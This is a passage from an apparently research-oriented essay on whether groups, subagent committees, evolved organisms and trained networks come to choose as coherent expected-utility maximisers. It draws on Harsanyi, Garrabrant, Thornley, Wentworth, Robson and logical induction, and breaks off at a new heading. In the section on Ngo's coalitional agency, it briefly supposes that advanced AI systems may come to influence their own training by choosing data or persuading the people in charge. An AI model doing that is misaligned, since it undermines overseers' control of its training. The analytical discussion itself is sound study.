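Harsanyi assumed that each individual's ranking satisfies these axioms and that the group's ranking does too. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. The group's utility must then have the form

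W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + c.

The weights can all be positive if the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one individual does and no individual prefers the other.

In the proof, the assumption about indifference means that W can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. If the group tosses a coin between two lotteries, each individual's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two lotteries. W is also an expected utility, so it averages in the same way. W must therefore be a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities plus a constant.

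Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group maximises expected utility and determines which utility function such a group has if it is efficient. It therefore can't establish that an efficient group must maximise expected utility.

The known probabilities matter too. Suppose X and Y both want an item worth 1 to whoever gets it. X thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and Y thinks it is 20%. If they agree to give the item to X if it rains and to Y if it doesn't, each expects 0.8. A coin toss would give each an expected 0.5, so both prefer the bet. Andrew Critch showed in 2017 that when beliefs differ, an efficient policy scales each party's weight in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. If X and Y start with equal weights, rain changes the ratio to 4:1 in favour of X. One can still describe the bet as maximising a single expected utility, but only with a utility function in which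 the value of serving X depends on the weather.

### Weights that shift between situations

Suppose the group faces two situations once each. In situation 1 it can give 2 to X or 1 to Y, and in situation 2 it can give 1 to X or 2 to Y. Either choice is efficient within its own situation, because changing it would take something away from the part it favours. The totals tell the policies apart:

| Favoured in situation 1 | Favoured in situation 2 | Total for X | Total for Y |
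|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 3 | 0 |
| X | Y | 2 | 2 |
| Y | X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | Y | 0 | 3 |

Favouring Y in situation 1 and X in situation 2 leaves each part with 1, while the opposite policy would give each 2. A group that maximises a weighted sum favours Y in situation 1 only if Y's weight is at least twice X's, and favours X in situation 2 only if X's weight is at least twice Y's. No positive weights meet both conditions, but each of the other three policies maximises the sum for some fixed pair of positive weights.

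This is a reason to expect training to make choices more coherent. If a loss averages over both situations and falls when either part gets more, it is higher for (1, 1) than for (2, 2). When the loss is minus the sum of the two totals, correcting either choice alone raises the sum from 2 to 3, so training can correct them one at a time.

The pressure depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose situation 1 makes up 90% of the training cases. Favouring Y there and X in situation 2 gives averages of 0.1 for X and 0.9 for Y. Reversing both choices would give 1.8 and 0.2, which is worse for Y. But the group could favour Y in every case of situation 2 and X in two-ninths of the cases of situation 1. The averages would then be 0.4 and 0.9, a gain of 0.3 for X without any loss to Y. If situation 1 makes up 99.9% of the cases, the gain is only 0.003, and if situation 2 never occurs in training,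 there is no gain. A network could therefore trade X's interests against Y's at one rate in familiar situations and at a very different rate in situations that training left out.

### A strict preference for a coin toss

Suppose the group faces a single decision between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it chooses the first option with probability p, the expected utilities are p and 1 − p. These always add up to 1, so every mixture is efficient. If the group maximises their product, p(1 − p), it strictly prefers a fair coin toss to either option, because the product is 1/4 for the toss and 0 for each option on its own.

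A group that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin toss to the better of the two options. It values the toss at the average of W(1, 0) and W(0, 1), which cannot be higher than the larger of the two. If it weights the parts equally, it is indifferent and might well toss a coin, but it would give up nothing to do so. A group that maximises the product of the parts' expected utilities would prefer a costly toss that leaves each part with an expected 0.4 to either option outright, because 0.16 is more than 0. A group that weights the parts equally would reject the same toss, because it values the toss at 0.8 and either option at 1.

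Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, has developed this idea under the name of geometric rationality. In one version, an agent has several utility functions with weights pᵢ that add up to 1, and it ranks lotteries by

E[U₁]^p₁ × E[U₂]^p₂ × …

With only one utility function, this is ordinary expected utility. With several, it can violate the independence axiom, which Garrabrant rejects.

He illustrates the violation with a married couple choosing where to live. Suppose Atlanta is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, Boston is worth 1 to Alice and 4 to Bob, and the couple maximise the product of their utilities. They choose Boston, because 4 is more than 3. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which would be worth 1 to Alice and 10 to him. With Atlanta as the fallback, their expected utilities are 1.4 and 8.2, and the product is about 11.5. With Boston as the fallback,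 they are 1 and 8.8, and the product is 8.8. The couple now plan to live in Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job, which favours Alice in the unlikely case because Bob already does very well in the likely one.

If the job falls through and they reconsider, they will want Boston again, and someone could charge them for the switch. Garrabrant's couple avoid this by keeping to the plan, even though the possibility that justified it is gone. A person needs memory or commitment to do that, but a trained network may not, because training fixes its policy before any particular case comes up. However, reinforcement learning normally maximises average reward, and a coin toss never has a higher average reward than the better option, so this kind of training would not favour a preference for the toss.

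Garrabrant suggests another source in *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*. Kelly bettors, who stake the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run, almost certainly end up with all the money, so natural selection might favour geometric rationality. He considers his case far from sound. A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which is an ordinary expected utility. The product rule takes the logarithm after averaging over chance, and only that order produces a strict preference for the toss. The success of Kelly bettors is therefore not evidence for the coin-tossing group.

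Defenders of expected utility have two replies to the example. The first is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that "X gets the item after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "X gets the item". An expected-utility maximiser can then prefer the toss, but if outcomes may include any fact about how the choice was made, almost any behaviour fits some utility function. The second reply is that the group could toss one coin at the start to choose its weights and then keep them permanently. This is equally efficient in expectation, and the group acts as a single maximiser afterwards, but the loser of the toss gets nothing from then on.

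### Bargainers who do not look ahead

Maximising the product of utilities is also John Nash's 1950 solution to a bargaining problem in which both parties get nothing if they fail to agree. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), Peyton Young showed that players can approach this solution without aiming at fairness or looking ahead.

Young's model has two populations, such as landlords and tenants. In each period, one landlord and one tenant meet to divide a crop. Each names the share they want, and they get those shares if the demands are compatible and nothing otherwise. Each player looks at a random sample of the other side's recent demands and usually chooses the best reply to it, but occasionally makes a mistake. As in the stag hunt with rare errors, the populations end up spending nearly all their time at one outcome, which here is the customary division that takes the most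 mistakes to upset.

Suppose the custom is half each and shares change in steps of 1%. A landlord whose utility is proportional to his share finds that some tenants in his sample demanded 51%. If he still asks for 50%, he gets nothing from tenants like these, while 49% is safe. He backs down once they make up more than 2% of his sample. Suppose a tenant's utility is the square root of the share, so that tenants are more averse to risk. A tenant in the same position backs down at about 1%, since

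1 − √(49/50) ≈ 0.01.

The custom therefore tends to shift in the landlords' favour. When landlords get two-thirds and tenants one-third, both sides back down at about 1.5%, and this division also maximises the product of the utilities. If landlords consult larger samples than tenants, it takes more mistakes to move them, so they end up with a larger share. In the formula, the sample sizes become exponents on the two utilities.

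These players are short-sighted, but they need records. The model also predicts only how they divide something, and it includes no agreements to toss a coin. It is relevant here because the implied weights depend on the particular bargain.

Suppose X and Y bargain separately over a divisible good in each of the two situations above. In situation 1 the whole good is worth 2 to X or 1 to Y, and in situation 2 it is worth 1 to X or 2 to Y. With equal samples and utilities proportional to the shares, the custom in each situation is to divide the good in half. X and Y then get utilities of (1, 0.5) in situation 1 and (0.5, 1) in situation 2, for a total of (1.5, 1.5). Each custom is efficient by itself, but giving X the whole good in situation 1 and Y the whole good in situation 2 would yield (2, 2). Selection within each situation can produce two efficient customs that are inefficient together,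 and neither will change unless something compares results across the two situations.

### Exploitation and the coherence theorems

Alignment researchers have often cited theorems as showing that an agent either maximises expected utility or follows a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley examines the cited theorems and finds that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but they don't constrain the agent's preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

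Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. An agent that lacks a preference between two things may be indifferent, or it may have what he calls a preferential gap. If it is indifferent, adding a dollar to either option makes it prefer that option. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function fits that pattern, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg with the dollar would have more.

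Thornley argues that such an agent can avoid exploitation by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Otherwise, it might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. The rule protects the agent and never requires it to act against a preference, provided that it knows in advance which trades are coming and can reason backwards from the last one. The agent also has to remember what it turned down, so a component with neither memory nor foresight couldn't follow the rule.

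Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves that an agent without foresight cannot be forced into a loss if its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, because at some step its preferences leave it free to refuse. It can still lose by accident if it chooses arbitrarily at that step. Petersen's remedy is a rule for choosing among whole plans, which requires foresight. Training could eliminate the accidental losses of a component that can't look ahead, but only those that occur during training and raise the training loss.

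Petersen also argues that an agent can follow the plan-based rule without gradually acquiring complete preferences. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. Its destination is then predictable, but this does not show that it preferred hay. One critic of the post objects that the agent still completes its preferences under this rule, but does so all at once at the start, when it picks its plan.

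Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires completeness. Johan Gustafsson defends the axiom in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), along with transitivity and independence, although Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that rationality does not require it. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, shows that dropping the axiom leaves a set of expected utilities in place of a single one.

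Some of the replies to Thornley concern the word "theorem". One commenter gave a short proof about an agent that puts a price on every move between states of the world and cannot lose money on any round trip. If the agent would pay to go from state A to state B and from B to C, it must demand money to go from C back to A. Thornley accepts the proof but replies that it excludes only cycles, and the commenter concedes that pricing every move already assumes completeness. Another commenter said that by the same standard there would be no impossibility theorems about voting, because those have assumptions too. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and proves it false in general.

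A group can be immune to exploitation by outsiders and still miss most of the payoff available to it. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, call play jointly coherent if an outsider cannot use the players collectively as a money pump. They prove that a combination of strategies is jointly coherent exactly when it has a positive probability in some correlated equilibrium, where each player receives a private recommendation and nobody gains by departing from it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player told to cooperate always gains by defecting, so the only jointly coherent outcome is joint defection, which is inefficient.

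### Committees with vetoes

Wentworth's pizza committee in *Why Subagents?* is an example of a general result. If an agent's preferences contain no cycles and there are finitely many options, some committee of utility maximisers with vetoes has the same preferences. The smallest such committee may have two members or many more, depending on how the gaps in the agent's preferences are arranged. The result also covers preferences that depend on the past. Someone might prefer New York to Boston when arriving from Washington but Boston to New York when arriving from Philadelphia. To model this, Wentworth counts "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states. In a market, the hidden part of the state is how wealth is distributed among the traders, who never decide to redistribute it among themselves. Wentworth left open whether the result extends to choices under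 uncertainty.

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that such a committee has a reason to turn itself into a single maximiser. They use themselves as the members, with these utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose half the time they hold mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With both vetoes, David's utility averages 2 and John's averages 1.5. If both give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and the averages rise to 2.5 and 2. Across the two cases,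 they have in effect traded mushroom for pepperoni.

The contract needs adjusting if the two offers are not equally frequent. When the chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni comes up three times as often as the other offer, David would lose by giving up his veto altogether, because his average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. If he gives it up with a probability of one-third, the expected amount of anchovy stays the same and both members gain 0.25. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the committee can keep making such improvements until its choices fit a single utility function. They note that members with different beliefs about future offers may not find terms that suit both. Private information could also prevent a deal, as it does between Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller.

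The parts of a network usually can't sign contracts, but Wentworth and Lorell point out that a designer, evolution or gradient descent could arrange their preferences in advance. This version of the argument matters most for training, but it requires training to reward what the members value. Gradient descent will remove John's veto if doing so lowers the loss, whether or not John and David would both gain.

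In the discussion of the essay, Thornley replied that a committee can keep its preferential gaps and still avoid the loss if it refuses any sequence of trades that leaves some member worse off, and no member better off, than another available sequence would. Wentworth answered that such a committee would have to know which trades were coming. Two people who are offered anchovy in exchange for their mushroom pizza usually don't know whether anyone will offer pepperoni later.

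Thornley accepts that an optimiser with foresight could improve an agent without it by filling in its preferences, but he does not think this always helps. Suppose the agent has a gap between A and B. In half of its environments, choosing A means missing a better version of A, and in the other half, choosing B means missing a better version of B. If it chooses A with probability p, the chance that it misses something better is

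0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Training would have nothing to gain here from a fixed preference. It gains only if one kind of environment is more common or one kind of loss is larger.

### Coalitions and parts that cannot bargain

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that a coalition of capable agents would choose to merge into a single maximiser. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and each values an extra slice the same however much they already have. A merged agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets the cake, and the smallest incentive could make it take everything from one of them. Alice and Bob also have reasons to misstate their utilities before the merger and to break the agreement afterwards. Ngo expects such parties to agree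 on a procedure that each does best to follow honestly, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. One critic replies that if Alice and Bob are indifferent to risk, each would accept a gamble on the whole cake that gives them slightly more on average. Ngo agrees for ideal bargainers but thinks the argument fails once they can lie or break the deal.

*Coalitional agency* (2024) describes such an agent under three assumptions. First, its goals act as subagents that pursue their own interests with situational awareness, meaning that they take account of what they are and what could change them. Second, the agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how the agent's goals develop. Third, outside incentives affect the bargaining but don't dominate the agent's behaviour.

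Ngo calls the proposal speculative and considers situational awareness less plausible the smaller the subagent is. A part that represents a broad view of the world might have it, but a neuron or a circuit for modular addition doesn't seem capable of it. He also recognises that gradient descent changes a network whether or not the change serves the network's goals. He replies that advanced systems may come to influence their own training, for instance by choosing the data or persuading the people in charge. Only the system as a whole would have that influence, so it would not give an individual circuit any power to bargain.

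Parts that don't bargain make no threats or promises, and they need no one to enforce an agreement. The trained weights hold them to their roles until further training changes the weights. Good incentives still matter, because selection can produce behavior that exploits a loophole in a procedure, just as deliberate scheming can. Ngo suggests auctions to decide which part's plan the agent follows. In Chang and colleagues' auction experiments, the wrong payment rule led to inflated bids even though the bidders only adjusted to past earnings.

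Some of the procedures on Ngo's list need no bargaining, such as putting each part in sole charge of one type of decision. Training could set up this division by itself. If X controls situation 1 and Y controls situation 2, and each takes an option worth 2 to itself, a single maximiser with equal weights would make the same choices, so testing the network on those two situations cannot distinguish the two designs. But the network might meet a new situation that it treats like situation 1, where the options are 1 for X or 5 for Y. X would then be in control and take the 1, whereas the single maximiser would choose the 5 for Y.

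## Which preferences selection favours

Natural selection favours variants that leave more offspring. When each individual's luck is independent of everyone else's, this produces organisms that choose whatever brings the most offspring on average. Their choices fit expected-utility maximisation, with offspring as the utility, even if they never reasoned about utility or bargained over it. This result does not hold when all the members of a type share the same luck.

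### Independent and shared luck

In a simple example, two types of organism reproduce without sex. The safe type multiplies by 1.2 in each generation. Each member of the risky type multiplies by 2 or by 0.6 with equal chance, for an average of 1.3.

If each member's luck is independent, about half of a large risky population does well in each generation, so the risky type grows by a factor of 1.3 per generation. If the two types start in equal numbers, the risky type outnumbers the safe type by about 3,000 to 1 after 100 generations.

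If all members share the same luck, perhaps because they depend on the same weather, the risky type doubles in a good generation and shrinks to 0.6 of its size in a bad one. One good and one bad generation together multiply it by 1.2, so its long-run growth factor is √1.2, or about 1.095, per generation. Over 50 good and 50 bad generations it grows by a factor of about 9,100, while the safe type grows by a factor of about 83 million. The expected size of the risky type is still larger, but only because of a few extremely lucky histories. The risky type is ahead after 100 generations only if at least 58 of them were good, and the probability of that is about 7%.

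In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, Robson (1996) analysed both cases in general. In a fixed environment, selection favours the type with the most expected offspring, and its choices among gambles over goods such as food satisfy the expected utility theorem. In a random environment, the favoured type is strictly less averse to independent risk than to risk that everyone shares, and its choices violate the theorem.

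In both cases, a member of the risky type has an equal chance of 2 or 0.6 offspring. No utility function that depends only on its own number of offspring could rank that gamble above a guaranteed 1.2 in one case and below it in the other.

Robson also shows that selection may favour a gamble that looks worse in every respect. Suppose a different gamble multiplies a type by 2.1 or 0.7 with equal chance, but all its members share the result. Both numbers are higher than in the original gamble, yet the type grows by a factor of only √(2.1 × 0.7), or about 1.21. A type whose members take the original gamble with independent luck grows by a factor of 1.3, so it outgrows the other.

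Selection can also favour randomising when the risk is shared. Suppose each member of a type independently takes the shared risk with probability 1/4 and plays safe otherwise. The type multiplies by 1.4 in good generations and 1.05 in bad ones, or about 1.212 per generation, which is more than a type that always takes the risk or one that always plays safe. Selection can therefore produce the strict preference for randomising that Garrabrant's geometric rationality allows.

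### A utility function for the lineage

The choices become coherent again if the whole lineage counts as the agent and the logarithm of its growth as the utility.

| What the lineage does | Growth factor | Expected logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| All take the risk, independent luck | 1.3 | 0.262 |
| A quarter take the risk, shared luck | 1.4 or 1.05 | 0.193 |
| All play safe | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| All take the risk, shared luck | 2 or 0.6 | 0.091 |

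Heller and Nehama describe this as logarithmic utility for shared risk combined with linear utility for individual risk. The calculation averages over the members of the lineage, takes the logarithm, and then averages over the possible environments. Averaging over members before taking the logarithm makes a private coin toss worthwhile.

They also mention that an individual's utility can be defined as its number of offspring divided by the population's average. In a population where a quarter of the members take the risk, a safe member scores 1.2/1.4 in good generations and 1.2/1.05 in bad ones, which averages exactly 1. A member that takes the risk scores 2/1.4 in good generations and 0.6/1.05 in bad ones, which also averages 1, so neither can gain by changing. But this utility depends on what everyone else does. Taking the risk has a higher expected score than playing safe if all the others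 play safe, and a lower one if they all take the risk.

The same behaviour also looks like pessimism. An individual that judged choices by their expected number of offspring, but treated the chance of a bad generation as 4/7 instead of 1/2, would expect 1.2 offspring from either choice. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* finds that selection for fitness leads to this kind of distortion. Its co-author Jones told Stanford News (2020) that pessimism is useful "any time where you have to avoid zero". A lineage has to avoid zero because one generation without offspring makes it extinct.

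Not all shared risk has this effect. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* models a population in continuous time and distinguishes natural disasters, which remove part of the population at once, from environmental variations, which change birth and death rates. For environmental variations, the behaviour that selection favours does have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Rates add up over time, so a growth rate of 0.1 in half the years and 0.3 in the others has the same long-run effect as a constant 0.2.

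Exponentiated gradient descent resembles the case of changing rates. It multiplies a component's share by exp(ηf), so the logarithm of the share adds up the component's fitness f over time. If one component's fitness is 2 or 0.6 with equal chance at each training step, and another's is always 1.2, the risky component eventually has the larger share because its average fitness is 1.3. So Robson's result is no reason to expect this training rule to produce an aversion to shared risk.

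### Correlated partners and conditional expected utility

Selection also depends on whether an individual's strategy is correlated with its partner's. When partners meet at random, the replicator equation eliminates any strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some other strategy against every partner. This happens because the logarithm of the ratio of the dominated strategy's share to the better strategy's share falls at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs. Other evolutionary models can preserve strictly dominated strategies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* notes.

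In 1994 the philosopher Brian Skyrms argued that selection can favour a strictly dominated strategy when pairing is correlated, and that this has a counterpart in the theory of rational choice. For example, cooperation is strictly dominated in the prisoner's dilemma. But with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an assortment of 0.6, cooperators average about 3 when nearly everyone cooperates, and rare defectors average 2.6.

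Skyrms took his framework from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, which evaluates an action a by its conditional expected utility:

V(a) = Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b), summed over the partner's possible moves b.

In the formula, the probability of each of the partner's moves is conditional on the action. With an assortment of 0.6, the formula gives the same values, 3 and 2.6. In Leonard Savage's older version of expected utility, the probabilities of the partner's moves don't depend on the action, so a strictly dominated action can never have the highest expected utility.

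Many decision theorists reject Jeffrey's formula for such cases, because a player's cooperation does not cause the partner to cooperate. Their objection is about what a reasoner should do and does not affect selection. The shares of cooperators and defectors depend on the payoffs each type receives, which already include the effect of the correlation.

Jeffrey's theory also includes a test called ratifiability, which an action passes if it would still look best to someone who supposed they had already chosen it. Skyrms used a variant of this test to generalise the evolutionarily stable strategy. In his variant, a strategy passes if it has the highest conditional expected payoff when nearly everyone uses it. At an assortment of 0.6, cooperation passes and defection fails. At 0.4, both fail, and the population settles at the mixture of one-third cooperators and two-thirds defectors calculated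 earlier.

If the correlation is perfect, everyone meets only their own type, so a strategy's success depends only on how well it does against itself. Skyrms showed that a strictly efficient strategy must then win. Critics object that his evolutionary explanations depend heavily on a form of correlation that may be doubtful.

In these models, selection favours the strategy with the highest expected payoff, calculated from a fixed table of payoffs, so it can favour a dominated strategy without being incoherent. The probabilities in that calculation change with the make-up of the population, so the same payoffs can favour cooperation when it is rare and defection when cooperation is common.

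### Choices that go in a circle

*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) challenges coherence more directly by describing a forager whose choices maximise fitness but are not transitive. An option that the animal doesn't choose now can still matter because it may insure against a run of bad luck later.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A well-fed animal has access to two of three food sources. Source A gives it 6 expected offspring, and source C gives it 7. Source B gives it 10 half the time and otherwise leaves it weak. A weak animal gets 6 expected offspring from source C but none from A or B.

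| Available sources | Expected offspring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 6, B: 5 | A |
| B and C | B: 8, C: 7 | B |
| C and A | C: 7, A: 6 | C |

The animal chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The gamble is worth only 5 with A as the fallback, but C raises its value by 3, which is half of 6.

The example also violates regularity, the principle that adding an option should never make an existing option more likely to be chosen. Given only A and B, the animal takes A. If C is also available, it switches to B, although it does not choose C while well fed. Trimmer uses models of this type to show that optimal choices can violate regularity, and can do so under a wider range of conditions when options may disappear.

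One reply is that the table leaves out part of what the animal is choosing. "B with C to fall back on" and "B with only A to fall back on" are different prospects, worth 8 and 5. With the prospects described in full, the values are 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the cycle disappears. A trader also couldn't easily take money from the animal by offering these swaps in turn. The animal would give up B for A only after the trader removed C. Removing C lowers the value of B from 8 to 5, but it isn't a trade that the animal accepted.

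A detail counts as part of an option here only if it affects the animal's later reproduction. This restriction keeps the reply from being empty, because it implies that the inconsistency will disappear if an experimenter keeps the animal's state and prospects the same.

*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) tested a related prediction on starlings. The birds chose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter delay, and both options provided the same amount of food per second of delay. In earlier studies, researchers had found that adding a decoy, an inferior third option, could change animals' preferences between the other two, and had interpreted this as irrational.

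Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that decoys affected preferences only by changing how much the animals had eaten. They first gave birds extra food, without decoys, to imitate the decoys' effect on intake. The birds preferred the larger amount more strongly when their total intake was lower. In another experiment, two groups of six birds had decoys. The same difference appeared in the group whose intake varied with the decoy, though it fell just short of statistical significance. It was absent in the group that received extra food to equalise intake. With only six birds, that absence is weak evidence on its own, but the experiment without decoys shows that intake alone can change the preference.

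Some circular choices seem to have a different cause. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, nematode worms preferred the odour of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers traced this cycle to interactions between odours within single sensory neurons, and ruled out that it appeared only because they had combined the choices of worms with consistent but different preferences. Yet according to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, worms of the same species choose between foods as if maximising utility, even when both the quality and the amount of food vary.

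So one nervous system can be consistent about one kind of choice and inconsistent about another. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (2007), also by Houston, McNamara and Steer, offers a general explanation: selection acts on how well a rule performs overall, and a bad decision may be a side effect of a rule that usually works. This explanation fits the worms if the circular choice among odours rarely comes up in the wild or does them little harm.

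The fitness comparisons can also be inconsistent. If strain 1 outgrows strain 3 by 10% and strain 2 outgrows strain 3 by 4%, strain 1 should outgrow strain 2 by about 6%. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports violations of this rule in several combinations of strains, typically by around 20 percentage points in either direction. Such violations mean that one fixed score per strain can't predict every contest, though they don't necessarily produce a cycle.

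### A market whose beliefs become coherent

Selection can also act on rules for betting. In the simplest version, two traders bet on a long series of statements. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and a share in its negation pays 1 if the statement is false. One trader always gives the next statement an 80% chance of being true, and the other always gives it 40%. Each trader divides all its money between the two kinds of share in proportion to its beliefs.

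If the traders start with equal wealth, supply and demand balance at a price of 0.6. If the statement is true, the first trader's share of the money rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the price of the next statement rises to about 0.67. In general,

new share = old share × (trader's belief in what happened) / (its price).

This has the same form as the replicator equation for separate generations, with the belief as the fitness and the price as the average fitness. It is also Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, although neither trader revises its belief. If eight of the first ten statements are true, the first trader has 97% of the money and the price is 0.79.

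The result depends on which traders are present. Suppose one trader believes 40% of statements are true, another believes 80%, and the opening price is 0.6. If 60% of statements are true, that price is exactly right. But the first trader gradually takes all the money, because a belief of 0.4 loses slightly less per bet in the long run than a belief of 0.8. Selection therefore moves the price away from the correct value and towards 0.4, because neither trader holds the correct belief.

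*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a much more powerful market, in which traders bet on mathematical statements. A trader here is any rule for buying and selling that a computer can carry out in a practical amount of time. A separate process gradually settles the bets by proving more and more theorems. An algorithm sets the prices so that no trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. The researchers call such a market a logical inductor and interpret its prices as a reasoner's probabilities.

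Each price provably converges to a limit. Otherwise the price of some statement would keep falling below one level and rising above a higher one, and a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying at the low price and selling at the high one.

They also prove that the limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that coherence requires a statement to be no more probable than anything it implies. Suppose statement S implies T, but S costs 0.7 and T costs 0.6. A trader who sells S and buys T gains 0.1 at once. It can't lose this gain later, because if S turns out true and the trader has to pay out on it, T is also true and pays the trader the same amount. A trader that repeats this whenever the gap appears would exploit the market, so the gap can't persist.

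This is a strong result, since no trader needs to have coherent beliefs or know what the others are doing. The money does what Dutch book arguments ask of a careful reasoner. But the result depends on the following conditions:

- The set of possible traders includes one that would profit from each persistent inconsistency.
- The theorem-proving process keeps supplying the results that settle bets.
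- The price-setting algorithm takes the traders' strategies into account and leaves them nothing to exploit.
- The market runs forever, because the theorem guarantees full coherence only in the limit.

*Logical Induction* also shows that many beliefs become reasonable well before the theorem-proving process settles the statements they concern. The paper presents this as the main advantage over earlier methods that were coherent only in the limit. But as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out, the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner would need for a particular task.

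A trained network doesn't obviously meet any of these conditions. It has a fixed number of parts and stops training after a finite time. If it answers two questions inconsistently, there may be no part that would gain influence by correcting the inconsistency, especially if the questions never appear together in the training data.

The theorem also concerns only beliefs, so a reasoner with coherent probabilities could still have circular preferences. Adding a utility function and choosing the action with the highest expected utility doesn't work in general. If the market wrongly predicts that an action would lead to disaster, the reasoner never takes that action, so no bet on its result is settled and no trader profits from correcting the price.

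### Selection among rules for deciding

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid this problem by judging rules only on the results of actions the agent actually takes. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. For each one, it chooses an option, estimates the reward (between 0 and 1), and then receives it. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option and promises a reward.

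A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two requirements. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must have tested it often enough to justify ignoring it. To test a hypothesis, the agent follows its recommendation and compares the reward with the prediction. Over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, the running total of rewards minus predictions from these tests must fall without limit.

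To show that such agents exist, the researchers use an auction similar to those of Baum and of Chang and colleagues. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for an option that pays 0.5 on average loses an average of 0.4 each time it wins, so with 2 units of wealth it can afford about five tests. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that adds up without limit over time, so even a bankrupt hypothesis eventually gets another chance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so it has no lasting effect on the accuracy of the estimates.

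The agent cares only about the current reward and keeps its record of the past in the wealth of its hypotheses. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a fixed reward and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π. If it can't predict these digits better than chance, it learns to choose the digit when the fixed reward is below 1/2 and the fixed reward when it is above. More generally, if the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a given reward, its long-run average reward is at least that high. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection against schemes for extracting money from the agent.

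These agents tend to follow conditional expected utility, which correlated selection also favours. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller, visible prize behind. The agent learns to take only the closed box, because that choice has brought the larger rewards.

When two such agents play each other, the outcome need not be efficient. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that they can converge to almost any pattern of play that gives each agent more than it could guarantee by sticking to a single action. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the guaranteed payoff is 1, so the agents can reach joint cooperation without patience, but they can also reach patterns that give both barely more than 1. Cooperation can last because the agents learn only from what they try. If an agent tests defection in rounds when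 the other also defects, it earns 1, and a hypothesis that predicted more than 3 from defecting loses money. The proof shows that some pairs of agents would cooperate, but it doesn't show that typical pairs would.

The theory also requires considerable computing power, because an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a given time limit generally can't run within that limit itself. The theory doesn't extend the coherence theorem for beliefs to choices. Oesterheld and colleagues don't base their agents on expected-utility maximisation, although the agents do maximise expected utility when that is feasible. They leave open whether a modified version of their requirement would imply the coherence that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for beliefs.

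## What trained models show about coherent choice

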